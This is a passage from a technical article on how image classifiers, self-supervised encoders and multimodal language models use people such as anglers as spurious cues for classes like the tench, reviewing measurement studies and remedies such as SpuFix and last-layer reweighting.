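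The effect was stronger when the backgrounds came from classes of objects that people use. Fatima and colleagues pasted nine breeds of dog and a box turtle onto scenes from classes such as snorkel, volleyball and canoe. When the animal was 56 pixels wide and in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base classified 1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 38.6% when the animal was in the same position on its own background.

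These numbers need careful interpretation when the picture includes a person, because the researchers pasted everything inside the bounding box. A box around a tench usually includes the fingers that hold it, and a box around an occupied rocking chair includes most of the sitter, so the pasted "object" in such pictures contains part of a person too.

### A test for the rocking chair

Neither *Hard ImageNet* nor *Corner Cases* gives a separate result for the rocking chair. Fatima and colleagues removed objects from images in all 1,000 classes, including this one, but report no figure for it. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, because a program that traces whatever stands out inside the box could easily mask the child along with the chair, or instead of it.

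New photographs would do better, and a rocking chair is easier to work with than a live tench. One could put a camera on a tripod and photograph the same scene in four versions:

| Photograph | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A person in the rocking chair | Gives the starting accuracy |
| The same chair, empty | Tests whether the network needs the person |
| The same chair with a large cardboard box on the seat | Hides about as much of the chair as the person did |
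| The same person in a folding chair | Tests whether the person pulls the prediction towards "rocking chair" |

The test includes a cardboard box because removing the person takes away a cue but also uncovers the chair's seat and back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "rocking chair" is 9 with the person, 9 when the chair is empty and 7 with a box of the same size in the person's place. The person then adds 2 points compared with the box, but uncovering the chair also adds 2, so comparing only the first two logits would suggest that the person makes no difference.

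Testing with a folding chair avoids the objection that an erased image has no right answer, because "folding chair" is one of the 1,000 classes. If the network labels the chair "rocking chair" more often when someone is sitting in it than when it is empty, the person is a likely reason. Here too, a cardboard box on the seat would show whether hiding part of the chair has the same effect.

Taking the photographs in matched sets also reduces the number needed. Suppose the network recognised 12% of the chairs only when occupied and 2% only when empty. About 110 pairs would then detect the difference four times out of five. The pairs should include many different chairs and rooms, and both children and adults, because a network that has learned from family snapshots might respond to a toddler in a rocking chair but not to a grandfather.

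## Models trained without class labels: fish, anglers and image-text training

A network trained only on unlabelled photographs can learn to detect anglers very well, but it can't learn that anglers go with tench and not with goldfish. If someone later builds a fish classifier on top of it, the fish labels will provide that association, and people will be an easy cue to use.

Labels are expensive, so engineers often train one large encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and then train many small classifiers on its output. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, warns that a flaw in the encoder can spread to every model built on it.

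In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used photographs of fish to look for such a flaw in three well-known encoders. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching him. The figures below come from the preprint. According to BIFOLD, *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the work.

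### Matching two crops of a photograph

SimCLR, the first of the three encoders, makes two versions of every photograph by cropping it at random, changing its colours and blurring it. Training pushes the outputs for two versions of the same photograph together and the outputs for different photographs apart. For a crop $a$ whose partner is $b$, the loss is

$$\ell_a = -\ln \frac{e^{s(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq a} e^{s(a,k)/\tau}} ,$$

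where $s$ measures the similarity of two outputs on a scale from −1 to 1, $\tau$ is a constant, and $k$ runs over all the other crops in the batch. This is the usual softmax and cross-entropy, except that the "correct class" is the other crop of the same photograph.

The second encoder, Barlow Twins, also matches crops but never compares one photograph with another. It therefore needs a different safeguard against a useless solution, in which the network gives every picture the same output and all the pairs match perfectly. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across a batch, between output $i$ for the first crops and output $j$ for the second crops. The loss is

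$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2 .$$

The first term favors agreement in each output across the two crops. The second, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, penalizes outputs that duplicate one another.

In both methods, a pattern helps most if it is visible in both crops, which favours the middle of the picture. If each crop covers 60% of the width and 60% of the height, every crop includes the centre of the photograph. A point near a corner, a tenth of the way in from the two nearest edges, is in one crop in 16, and in both crops of one pair in 256.

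Kauffmann and colleagues think this is why SimCLR and Barlow Twins emphasise people, who are often in the middle of the picture. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because anglers usually hold the fish in front of the chest, where it is just as central. But the angler's body is larger, and a red jacket may distinguish one fishing photograph from thousands of others better than a grey fish does. Training the same encoder with different crops would test the idea, but Kauffmann and colleagues report no such experiment.

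### Matching a photograph to its caption

OpenAI's CLIP learns from pictures and the text that accompanies them on the internet. One network encodes the picture and another encodes the text. The loss resembles SimCLR's, with the caption in place of the second crop, and trains CLIP to match each picture in a batch to its caption.

What CLIP learns to detect therefore depends on the captions people write. A caption may name the person in the picture or repeat a word from a sign or logo. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that this makes faces and printed text useful to CLIP. But anglers also tend to write down what they caught, so features that identify a coho salmon are useful to CLIP as well.

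### Splitting up the similarity of two pictures

An encoder has no score for "tench" that one could trace back to the fingers. Instead, one can ask why it gives two photographs similar outputs. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is output $k$ for photograph $x$, a common measure of the similarity between $x$ and $x'$ is the dot product

$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x') .$$

The method called BiLRP divides this number among pairs of patches, one from each photograph. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a network's output and works backwards. At each layer, LRP divides a unit's value among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does the same for pairs of units:

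$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,\,k'} R_{kk'} \left(\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{i} z_{ik}}\right)\left(\frac{z_{j'k'}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k'}}\right) .$$

Here $R_{kk'}$ is the part of the similarity that belongs to unit $k$ in the first picture and unit $k'$ in the second, and $z_{jk}$ is what unit $j$ in the layer below contributes to unit $k$. The sums over $i$ and $i'$ run over all the units in that lower layer, so each fraction is one unit's share of the total. In practice, it is quicker to run ordinary LRP on each output separately and multiply the results:

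$$\text{BiLRP}(y) = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')) ,$$

where $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of the first map by every entry of the second.

Suppose an encoder has one output, with a value of 3 for the first photograph and 2 for the second, so the similarity is 3 × 2 = 6. In the first photograph, LRP traces 2 of the 3 to the angler and 1 to the fish. In the second, it traces 1.5 to the angler and 0.5 to the fish. The pair of anglers then accounts for 2 × 1.5 = 3 of the 6, and the pair of fish for only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The remaining 2.5 comes from mixed pairs, an angler in one photograph and a fish in the other.

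Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of photographs of coho salmon. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the photographs mainly by the angler's body, while CLIP matched them mainly by the angler's face. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels mostly matched the fish. All four networks had the same basic architecture, so the difference must come from their training methods or data.

On photographs without people, classifiers built on the three encoders correctly identified which of 16 kinds of fish was shown 78% to 83% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Water and coral may have helped, but they're unlikely to explain all of that accuracy, so the researchers' conclusion that the encoders are "unresponsive to fish features" is too strong.

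The two findings are compatible because similarity and classification use the outputs differently. The dot product adds up the products without weighting them, so large outputs dominate it, but a classifier can give small outputs large weights. If the outputs for people contribute 90 to the similarity of two photographs and those for fish contribute 10, BiLRP will highlight the people, but a classifier can still rely mostly on the fish. There are also only a handful of BiLRP pictures, so they can't show how often each encoder matches anglers.

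The researchers also used t-SNE, which arranges items on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. On the fish maps, photographs with people tended to lie together for every model. That would also happen if an encoder grouped photographs only by species, because most of the people are in the same few classes.

### A test on 16 kinds of fish

To see whether classifiers inherit the encoders' emphasis on people, Kauffmann and colleagues kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its outputs to distinguish ImageNet's 16 kinds of fish. They then used Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, to separate the test photographs with people from those without.

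People are much more common with some fish than with others, so the researchers also reweighted the photographs with people. A class with more than ten of these photographs counted as if it had exactly ten. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Encoder | All photographs | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| SimCLR | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
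| CLIP | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| Supervised | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The researchers focus on the drop from the first column to the second, which is largest for Barlow Twins (7.5 points) and smallest for the supervised network (2 points). They take the drop as a sign that the classifiers on SimCLR and Barlow Twins use people as a cue.

But accuracy without people is also below the overall figure for all four networks. If the two groups divided up the test set, the overall figure would have to lie between theirs, so the weights must cause part of the drop.

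Luccioni and Rolnick's counts give a rough idea of how much the weights matter. In their audit, the five angling fish had about 31 photographs with people per class, and the other 11 fish had about four. Counting at most ten per class would reduce the angling fish from 78% of the photographs with people to about 54%, still well above their 31% share of the whole test set. If the angling fish are harder to tell apart, even a network that ignores people will be less accurate on the photographs with people.

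Two hypothetical networks illustrate the difference. I assume the limit of ten photographs per class also applies to those without people, although the researchers describe it only for those with people.

| Percentage correct | Ignores people | Uses people as a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Angling fish, with a person | 75 | 95 |
| Angling fish, no person | 75 | 70 |
| Other fish, with a person | 90 | 65 |
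| Other fish, no person | 90 | 90 |
| **All photographs** | 85.3 | 87.2 |
| **With people, reweighted** | 81.9 | 81.1 |
| **Without people, reweighted** | 85.3 | 83.8 |

Both networks do worse on the photographs with people, but only the one that uses people as a cue also does worse without them. The supervised network's accuracy fell by 4.3 points on the photographs without people, the largest drop of the four, so it may use people as a cue too. Alternatively, a tench with no angler may be harder to see, for instance because it is underwater.

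The samples are also small. With Luccioni and Rolnick's counts, the reweighted photographs with people are equivalent to about 146 equally weighted ones, so each accuracy in that column has a margin of error of six or seven points. The 2-point drop for the supervised network and the 2.7-point drop for CLIP could easily be due to chance. The detector may also have missed some hands, which would put a few anglers in the wrong group.

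Comparing networks on the same photographs avoids some of these problems, since each network faces the same class mix and difficulty. Barlow Twins did 8.6 points worse than the supervised network on photographs with people, but only 0.8 points worse on those without. This is the experiment's best evidence that an encoder does particularly badly on photographs with people. SimCLR was 5.6 points behind with people and 3.5 points behind without, so much of its deficit is unrelated to their presence. CLIP was within a point of the supervised network on both groups, even though its heatmaps for coho photographs centred on the angler's face.

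On the photographs with people, more than 70% of the classifiers' errors with SimCLR and Barlow Twins were wrong predictions of one of the six classes in which people are most common (the five angling fish and the stingray). For the supervised network, the share was 55.4%.

If these shares and the error rates use the same weights, Barlow Twins wrongly chose one of the six classes for at least 17% of the photographs and SimCLR for at least 15%, compared with 9% for the supervised network. All three wrongly chose one of the other ten classes for about 6% or 7%. Nearly all the extra mistakes by Barlow Twins and SimCLR were therefore in favor of the fish that usually appear with people, as one would expect if the classifiers treated a person as a sign of those fish.

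However, some of these mistakes must be confusions among the six classes, such as calling a coho a sturgeon. A person in the picture doesn't explain that mistake, because people are common in pictures of both. Counting only the goldfish, sharks and other rarely held fish that the classifiers mistook for angling fish would be more informative.

### Is the training method to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that flaws like these come less from the data than from the training method. The comparison of Barlow Twins with the supervised network gives this some support, because Barlow Twins normally trains on the same ImageNet photographs, including those of anglers, but without the labels.

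A second experiment, on eight kinds of truck, is better controlled because it changes only one thing. Some ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks have a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers added a similar logo to every test photograph, accuracy with CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55.1% of its errors were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. Accuracy with the other three encoders fell by less than one percentage point. SimCLR and Barlow Twins may have been less affected by the logo because it was in a corner, which fits the explanation about crops. Moving the logo to the centre would be a simple test.

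Neither experiment fully separates the effect of the training method from that of the training data. CLIP learned from a different collection of pictures, so its attention to logos and faces could come from that collection as much as from matching pictures to captions. The supervised network had an advantage because its training had already included labels for these fish. A fairer comparison might use a supervised network trained on other labels, such as dogs and furniture, and add the same linear classifier for fish.

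The data also matter in the second stage, because the linear classifier learns from the labelled fish photographs to associate people with coho.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, 2025) reports a similar interaction for a cue unrelated to people. Visual encoders store traces of how a camera took a picture and how software processed it, even when people can't see them. These traces can help or harm a classifier's predictions, depending on how they correlate with the labels. People in fish photographs probably act as a cue in the same way, with the training method affecting how prominent they are in the encoder's output and the labelled photographs determining how a classifier uses them.

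Researchers could measure the two effects separately by training both SimCLR and a supervised network on each of two collections that differ only in how often people appear with the fish. They could then build a classifier from each of the four networks, using fish photographs in which people are equally common in every class.

### Asking a language model whether it sees a tench

Multimodal language models combine an image encoder with a language model, so they can answer questions about a picture. When asked whether a photograph of an angler shows a tench, they can answer "no" instead of having to choose among 1,000 labels.

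*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automatically searches for the cues that influence such answers. For each class, GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with it. Further questions to GPT-4 filter out parts of the object, synonyms, and things that are hard to locate in a picture, such as sunlight. The object detector OWLv2 then looks for the remaining cues in every photograph and records its highest confidence for each.

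For each cue, the researchers take the $K$ photographs with the highest confidence, $U^+$, and the $K$ with the lowest, $U^-$. They ask the model about each photograph three times in slightly different words. If $a(x)$ is the share of "yes" answers for photograph $x$, the gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x \in U^+} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x \in U^-} a(x) .$$

On photographs that contain the object, a positive gap means that the model recognises it more often when the cue is present. On photographs without the object, it means more false alarms. The researchers ran both tests on the 100 classes in Neuhaus and colleagues' Spurious ImageNet, with $K = 50$, and list only the cue with the largest gap for each class and model. The results for the tench, in percentage points, are:

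| Model | Recognition | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Net, 10.0 | Net, 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | Dock, 8.7 | Lure, 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | Reed, 22.0 | Lure, 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Fishing rod, 18.0 | Lure, 20.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reed, 5.3 | Net, 2.0 |

Some of these gaps are probably noise. GPT-4o-mini's 5.3-point gap amounts to eight answers out of 150, and the largest of many gaps is likely to be big by chance. To measure this, Hosseini and colleagues took the largest gap from 16 random orderings of the photographs. That gap averaged 8.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 8.4 for LLaVA and 9.4 for Llama over the 100 classes. The gaps for reeds with Llama and fishing rods with LLaVA are about twice that size, so they are more convincing.

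LLaVA may also have raised false alarms by mistaking other fish for tench. The photographs came from the other 99 classes, which include the barracouta, the gar and the sturgeon, and a picture with a lure in it is quite likely to show one of these fish. For the sturgeon, the strongest cue for false alarms in four of the five models was "fish".

### Were people among the cues?

Nets, docks and rods all suggest angling, and a photograph with a rod in it often shows the angler too, so people could account for part of the gap for rods. The published tables list only the cues with the largest gaps, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 also proposed "fisherman" or "hand" for the tench. If it did, the gaps for those cues were no larger than the ones listed.

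The method can select people as cues. "Fisherman" was the strongest cue for recognising a grey whale with Llama, with a gap of 36 points. "Gymnast" was the strongest cue for false alarms about a balance beam in four of the five models, with gaps from 10 points for Qwen3.5 to 73.3 for Qwen2-VL. However, the photographs used for that class included gymnasts on parallel bars and horizontal bars, which a model could easily confuse with a beam. Running the search again with "person" and "hand" as required cues would test directly whether either is a cue for the tench.

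The researchers also tested four of the models on Spurious ImageNet, which includes the 75 photographs of people without a tench. Across all 100 classes, the models wrongly detected the object in 3.2% to 12.5% of the photographs with a spurious cue, compared with 0.3% to 2.2% of randomly chosen photographs. These rates are low given that Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs because image classifiers misclassified them. The averages combine photographs of people with those of flags, twigs and the other cues.

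Hosseini and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 difficult classes, after removing the object from each photograph by deleting the patches that contained it before encoding. The model still reported the missing object in 50.2% of photographs with the strongest cue and 37.2% of those without it. For skis, the strongest cue was goggles, with a gap of 56.7 points between photographs with and without them. Goggles usually appear with a skier, but also with snow.

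Newer models also show such gaps. In the recognition test on the same 15 classes, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series recognised a balance beam 14.7 points more often in photographs with spectators. A beam in a crowded arena is probably easier to recognise than one in a playground, so the spectators themselves may not be the reason.

Part of the problem seems to lie in the image encoder. Simple classifiers trained on the output of Qwen2-VL's encoder, without its language model, had an average gap of 8.2 points on Hard ImageNet, compared with 5.8 for the full model on the same ranking of photographs. But the gaps for individual classes were only weakly correlated between the two (0.25). Warning Qwen2-VL in the question that its strongest cue might be misleading didn't reduce the gap, which was 8.1 points with the warning and 6.2 without it.

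## Reducing the dependence: photographs, training and repair

A classifier that uses people as a sign of tench can miss a tench that nobody is holding, or label a person "tench" when there is no fish. Some remedies deal with only one of these errors, so it helps to know which classifiers make.

Plumb and colleagues used new photographs from Google Images to test whether a classifier missed fish. It recognised the tench in all 40 photographs of people holding one and in 39 of 40 that showed one in a net. It did worse on tench underwater, so they concluded that "tench without people" was too broad a description of the weakness.

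With only 40 photographs of each kind, the true accuracy on nets could be as low as about 87%. Some of the pictures may also have been in the training set, because ImageNet's organisers used Google too. But the result on nets shows that this network did not need hands in the picture. The other error is better documented, because Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of people without a tench that several networks label "tench".

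### Blurring and covering faces

The largest experiment on hiding people in ImageNet was about privacy. Yang and colleagues took the faces they had marked and either covered them with grey rectangles or blurred them. To blur a picture $I$, they enlarged each face box on every side by a tenth of its diagonal and made a mask $M$ with the value 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere. They then blurred both the picture and the mask, and mixed the blurred picture with the original:

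$$I_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{blurred}} \cdot I_{\text{blurred}} + (1 - M_{\text{blurred}}) \cdot I .$$

Far from any face, the mask is 0 and the picture is unchanged. Near the edge of a box, the mask is about 0.5, so a pixel with an original brightness of 0.8 and a blurred brightness of 0.6 becomes 0.7. The gradual change avoids a sharp border around the face.

They trained 15 networks on each version of the dataset and tested them on photographs treated the same way. Top-5 accuracy was 0.1 to 0.7 points lower with blurred faces than with the originals, and 0.3 to 1.0 points lower with covered ones. Top-1 accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points with blurred faces and 0.9 points with covered ones.

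The worst losses were in classes where the face overlaps the object. With blurring, top-5 accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. Blurring a harmonica player's face also blurs part of the harmonica, so these losses are weak evidence of whether the network used the player as a cue.

The small average losses also don't show that networks hardly use people. A picture of a tench held in two hands, with the angler's head out of frame, has no face to blur, and where there is a face, the arms and jacket remain visible. Because the training and test photographs were altered in the same way, a network could also learn to use the blur or grey rectangle itself as a sign of a person. The networks trained on blurred faces were in fact slightly more accurate on blurred test photographs (88.6% top-5) than on the originals (88.4%).

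Altering only the test photographs is a better check, and Yang and colleagues did this too, with 24 networks that had trained on the originals:

| Training photographs | Test photographs | Average loss in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Blurred | 0.4 |
| Grey over faces | Grey over faces | 0.7 |
| Original | Blurred | 0.7 |
| Original | Grey over faces | 1.1 |
| Original | Blue over faces | 1.5 |
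| Blurred | Original | 0.7 |

The losses in the rows with original training photographs look small because most test photographs have no face. A network's answers to unaltered photographs don't change, so the whole loss must come from the photographs with faces. If these make up 17% of the test set, as in ImageNet overall, accuracy on them fell by roughly 4 points with blurring, 6 with grey and 9 with blue.

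That effect is noticeable, but it includes the harmonicas and snorkels. Grey and blue patches also have different effects despite hiding exactly the same pixels, which shows that part of the loss comes from how strange the patch looks.

Results for a single class can also mislead. Blurring faces lowered top-1 accuracy for the Eskimo dog by 12.8 points and raised it for the Siberian husky by 16.9, although most pictures of either dog contain no human face. The two dogs look so alike that retraining can change which one a model picks. Their top-5 accuracy barely changed, so top-5 would be the safer measure to check for the tench and classes that look like it.

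### Leaving people out

A more drastic approach is to use only photographs without people. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) assembled about 1.4 million of these as a substitute for ImageNet in pretraining. They started with 100 million Flickr photographs and kept the 17 million with a suitable licence. They then discarded corrupted and single-colour files, along with photographs in which a detector found a face or a person, which left 6 million.

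They then limited each photographer to 80 pictures and paid annotators to check the remaining pictures for people, body parts and personal information such as number plates. The annotators flagged only about 2% of them, so the detectors had already found nearly all the people.

PASS has no labels, so it can't be used to train a classifier directly. Asano and colleagues used it to pretrain encoders, mostly with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method that matches crops of the same photograph. They then tested the encoders on other datasets. In 8 of 13 tests with a fixed encoder, PASS gave better results than ImageNet or the other collections they compared.

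PASS also differs from ImageNet in how its photographs were chosen, since nobody found them by searching for 1,000 named things. To isolate the effect of people, the researchers made a copy of ImageNet without them. They removed every photograph with a marked face, then every photograph in which their detectors found a person or body part. Pretraining on this reduced ImageNet instead of the full one barely changed the results in later tasks.

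Those tasks measured how useful the encoders were, not whether they used people as a cue. One result suggests that the remedy might not last. Encoders pretrained on PASS did as well as ImageNet ones after further training to predict human poses. A network pretrained without pictures of people can evidently learn about people later, so if its next dataset is full of anglers, it could also learn to associate them with tench.

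Asano and colleagues also trained networks with labels on the reduced ImageNet. Running one on photographs of people without a tench would be an easy, direct test of the remedy. But such a network could not replace an ordinary classifier, because nearly every bridegroom photograph contains a face and at most about 33 of the 1,300 would remain.

### Changing the mix

A milder remedy is to make people equally common in every class, so that a person is no longer evidence for a tench.

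Making people less common in a class's training photographs could mean removing or adding many photographs. Suppose a class has 1,300 training photographs and people appear in 61.6% of them, the combined share for the five angling fish. About 800 show people and 500 do not. To reduce the share to 7.8%, as in the other 11 fish classes, the organisers could keep only 42 of the 800 or add about 9,000 photographs without people. They could also keep all 1,300 and give each photograph with people about a twentieth of the usual weight in training, so that the classifier would learn mostly from the other 500.

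Neuhaus and colleagues considered discarding or downweighting photographs with spurious features, but judged that the labelling would take too much work across all the affected classes. It would take less work for people than for bird feeders, because good detectors for people already exist.

New photographs also need to show settings where the classifier does poorly. The one that Plumb and colleagues tested already did well on pictures of tench in nets, so more of those would probably improve it little. Pictures of tench in murky water might help more, but they would be much harder to collect.

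Generated pictures are an alternative, but a generator trained on ImageNet tends to put an angler in its pictures of tench, which is the association the new pictures are meant to weaken. One could instead add people to photographs of the other fish. Neuhaus and colleagues adapted a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, to insert a chosen cue into an existing photograph. When it added graffiti but no freight car, for example, the classifier's prediction changed to "freight car". The researchers did this to demonstrate the weakness, not to train a better network. The same tool could place a person beside a rock beauty, but it might also leave traces that a network could use as a new shortcut.

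Training on more photographs of all kinds gives mixed results. EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, averaged 0.83 on Spurious ImageNet after ordinary training and 0.92 after training that also used JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million photographs. But a ResNet-50 whose training used a billion Instagram pictures scored 0.850, while one trained only on ImageNet-1k scored 0.851. The two ResNet-50s were equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

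### Noise outside the object

A training method can also leave the person in the picture and make the person less useful. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* does this by adding random noise to everything except the labelled object. Let $x$ be the photograph, $y$ its label and $c$ a mask with values near 1 on core features and near 0 elsewhere. Training then looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise

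$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big) ,$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $f_\theta$ gives the logits and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. If the mask covers the tench completely, the fish stays clear while the angler's face and jacket become grainy. The network can then lower its loss by relying more on the fish.

Where no mask exists, the method sets $c$ to 1 everywhere, which makes it the same as ordinary training. The researchers wanted this because context sometimes helps. For example, a flame can hide a matchstick completely, and then the flame is the best evidence that the matchstick is there.

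They combined the noise with a penalty on the network's gradient outside the object. The gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, so the penalty trains the network to respond less to the surroundings. Compared with ordinary training, this combination raised accuracy by 12% on photographs with noise outside the core features and by 0.58% on clean photographs.

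Some of the gain may be tolerance for noise, because the network was both trained and tested on images with noisy surroundings. An angler is still visible under the noise, so the test doesn't show how well the network would recognise a tench in a net with no angler present. The gain is also an average over all kinds of surroundings, with no separate figure for people.

Singla and Feizi's audit found no spurious feature among the tench's top five, so the method treats all five as core. If one of them responds partly to fingers, its mask will keep the noise off the fingers as well as the fish.

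Switching to a different type of network does not reliably reduce the dependence. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* found transformers more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, while Neuhaus and colleagues found no clear advantage for either.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting needs less computation because it replaces only the trained network's final weights, which turn neural features into logits. The new weights are trained on a small set of photographs in which half of each class has the spurious cue and half does not. The idea is that the network already detects the object well enough but weights its features wrongly.

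For balancing to work well, the share of photographs with people has to be about the same in every class. Lowering it from 61.6% to 50% for the tench achieves little if it stays at 7.8% for the other fish, because people would still be 6.4 times as common in the tench photographs. Matching the shares would require new pictures of the rock beauty, since only one or two of its current photographs contain faces.

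The researchers who built Hard ImageNet, the set of 15 classes with strong spurious cues, tried both methods on it. They took two pretrained networks and trained only a new last layer on each to choose among the 15 classes. For the balanced set, they used the 100 photographs in each class with the strongest cues and the 100 with the weakest. They then repeated their erasure tests, in which a lower figure means less use of the surroundings.

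| Network | Method | Intact (%) | Object grey (%) | Box grey (%) | Foreground sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 94.3 | 75.9 | 69.4 | −0.18 |
| | Core risk minimisation | 92.9 | 76.2 | 69.1 | −0.08 |
| | Reweighting | 94.4 | 73.5 | 67.5 | −0.27 |
| | Both | 91.3 | 72.6 | 63.6 | −0.23 |
| DeiT-S | Ordinary | 96.8 | 84.2 | 80.5 | −0.19 |
| | Core risk minimisation | 96.4 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 0.02 |
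| | Reweighting | 96.7 | 81.3 | 77.0 | −0.20 |
| | Both | 96.5 | 82.4 | 77.0 | −0.10 |

The last column gives relative foreground sensitivity at the weaker of two noise levels. It is higher when noise on the object does more harm than noise around it.

The researchers write that the two methods can "considerably" reduce reliance on spurious features, but this is hard to see in the ResNet-50 results. Core risk minimisation barely changed the result with a grey object, from 75.9% to 76.2%, or about two photographs in 750. Reweighting lowered it to 73.5%, but foreground sensitivity got worse.

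Using both methods gave the lowest figure, 72.6%, or about 25 fewer photographs than ordinary training. But the network also got about 22 more intact photographs wrong. Greying out the object lowered its accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with 18.3 after ordinary training, so the network depended on the object about as much as before. In the test with a grey box, the drop grew from 24.9 to 27.7 points, which is a little more favourable.

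DeiT-S, a small transformer, did better. It lost almost no accuracy on intact photographs, and its accuracy with the object greyed out fell by two or three points. Its largest improvement came after core risk minimisation, in foreground sensitivity, the measure closest to what that method trains for.

The researchers acknowledge that some improvements are small and note that nearly all of each network stayed the same. A new last layer can only reweight what the network already detects, so it can't help much if the network has no good detector for a ski or a puck. Training the whole network might do more. The results also pool all 15 classes, so they don't show whether either method works on skiers and gymnasts or only on leaves and keyboards.

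### Subtracting a cue from one class

SpuFix, a method from Neuhaus and colleagues, changes no weights at all. It uses their component scores $\alpha_l(x)$, the amounts that patterns such as "humans" add to a class's logit. Whenever a component that they have marked as spurious adds to the logit, SpuFix takes that amount away again:

$$z_i^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = z_i(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_i} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\} ,$$

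where $\mathcal{S}_i$ is the set of spurious components for class $i$. If a component lowers the logit, SpuFix leaves it alone.

In the invented tench example from earlier, a visible angler adds 2 points to the tench logit, a missing one subtracts 3, and the strongest rival class has a logit of 6.

| Photograph | Tench logit before | After SpuFix | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angler with tench | 12 | 10 | Tench |
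| Tench alone | 7 | 7 | Tench |
| Angler alone | 7 | 5 | Rival class |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | Rival class |

The network no longer classifies the angler alone as a tench. But if murky water lowers the logit for the tench alone by another 2 points, that logit is 5 both before and after SpuFix, and the network still misses the fish. SpuFix can therefore reduce false alarms, but it doesn't help the network recognize a fish that it misses because nobody is holding it.

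Removing the negative part as well would give the murky tench a logit of 8, enough to classify it correctly. It would also raise the tench logit by 3 points for every photograph without people, including those with no fish, which could cause new false alarms.

The researchers found the components in one adversarially trained ResNet-50. To apply SpuFix to another network, they run both on the training photographs of a class and look for the direction in the second network that rises and falls most closely with the component score in the first. If $\tilde c(x)$ is the list of contributions from the second network's neural features, and $\bar{\tilde c}$ is its average over the class, that direction is

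$$b_l \propto \sum_{s} \big(\tilde c(x_s) - \bar{\tilde c}\big)\, \alpha_l(x_s) ,$$

scaled to length 1. Nobody has to label anything again. These are some of the mean scores on Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is perfect, with the accuracy on ordinary photographs:

| Network | Score before | Score after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
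| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| BEiT-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.921 | 0.927 | 88.6 | 88.6 |

SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score for the network in which the researchers found the components, but only 6% to 21% when transferred to the others in the table. It reduced accuracy very slightly, and Neuhaus and colleagues regard some of that loss as an improvement, because the network had been predicting pucks and balance beams that cropping had removed from the picture.

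These scores are somewhat circular, since the component scores also helped to choose the test photographs. The researchers also gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders, canals and flags without using any network, which makes them a fairer test. On these, SpuFix cut the adversarially trained network's errors from 6 to 3 for "hummingbird", from 8 to 4 for "gondola" and from 7 to 0 for "flagpole". This is good evidence that the method works beyond its own test set, but none of the three cues is a person.

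Spurious ImageNet includes people, and two of the classes that improved by more than 0.05 in ViT-B depend on them: "pole" on bare arms and legs, and "puck" on hockey players. The score for the plaster also improved, from 0.246 to 0.778 in the adversarially trained network. Singla and Feizi had found fingers to be a spurious cue for that class. The researchers plot the tench's scores before and after but don't give the numbers.

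SpuFix may also shift errors from one fish to another. The researchers marked components for people in four of the five angling fish, but not in the coho salmon. Suppose a dim photograph of an angler with a tench gives "tench" a logit of 8 and "coho" 7.5, and the angler contributes 1 point to each. SpuFix lowers the tench logit to 7 and leaves the coho logit at 7.5, so a correct answer becomes wrong. Such errors would hardly change the overall accuracy, because the validation set has only 50 photographs of tench, and misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points.

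### Newer models and different cues

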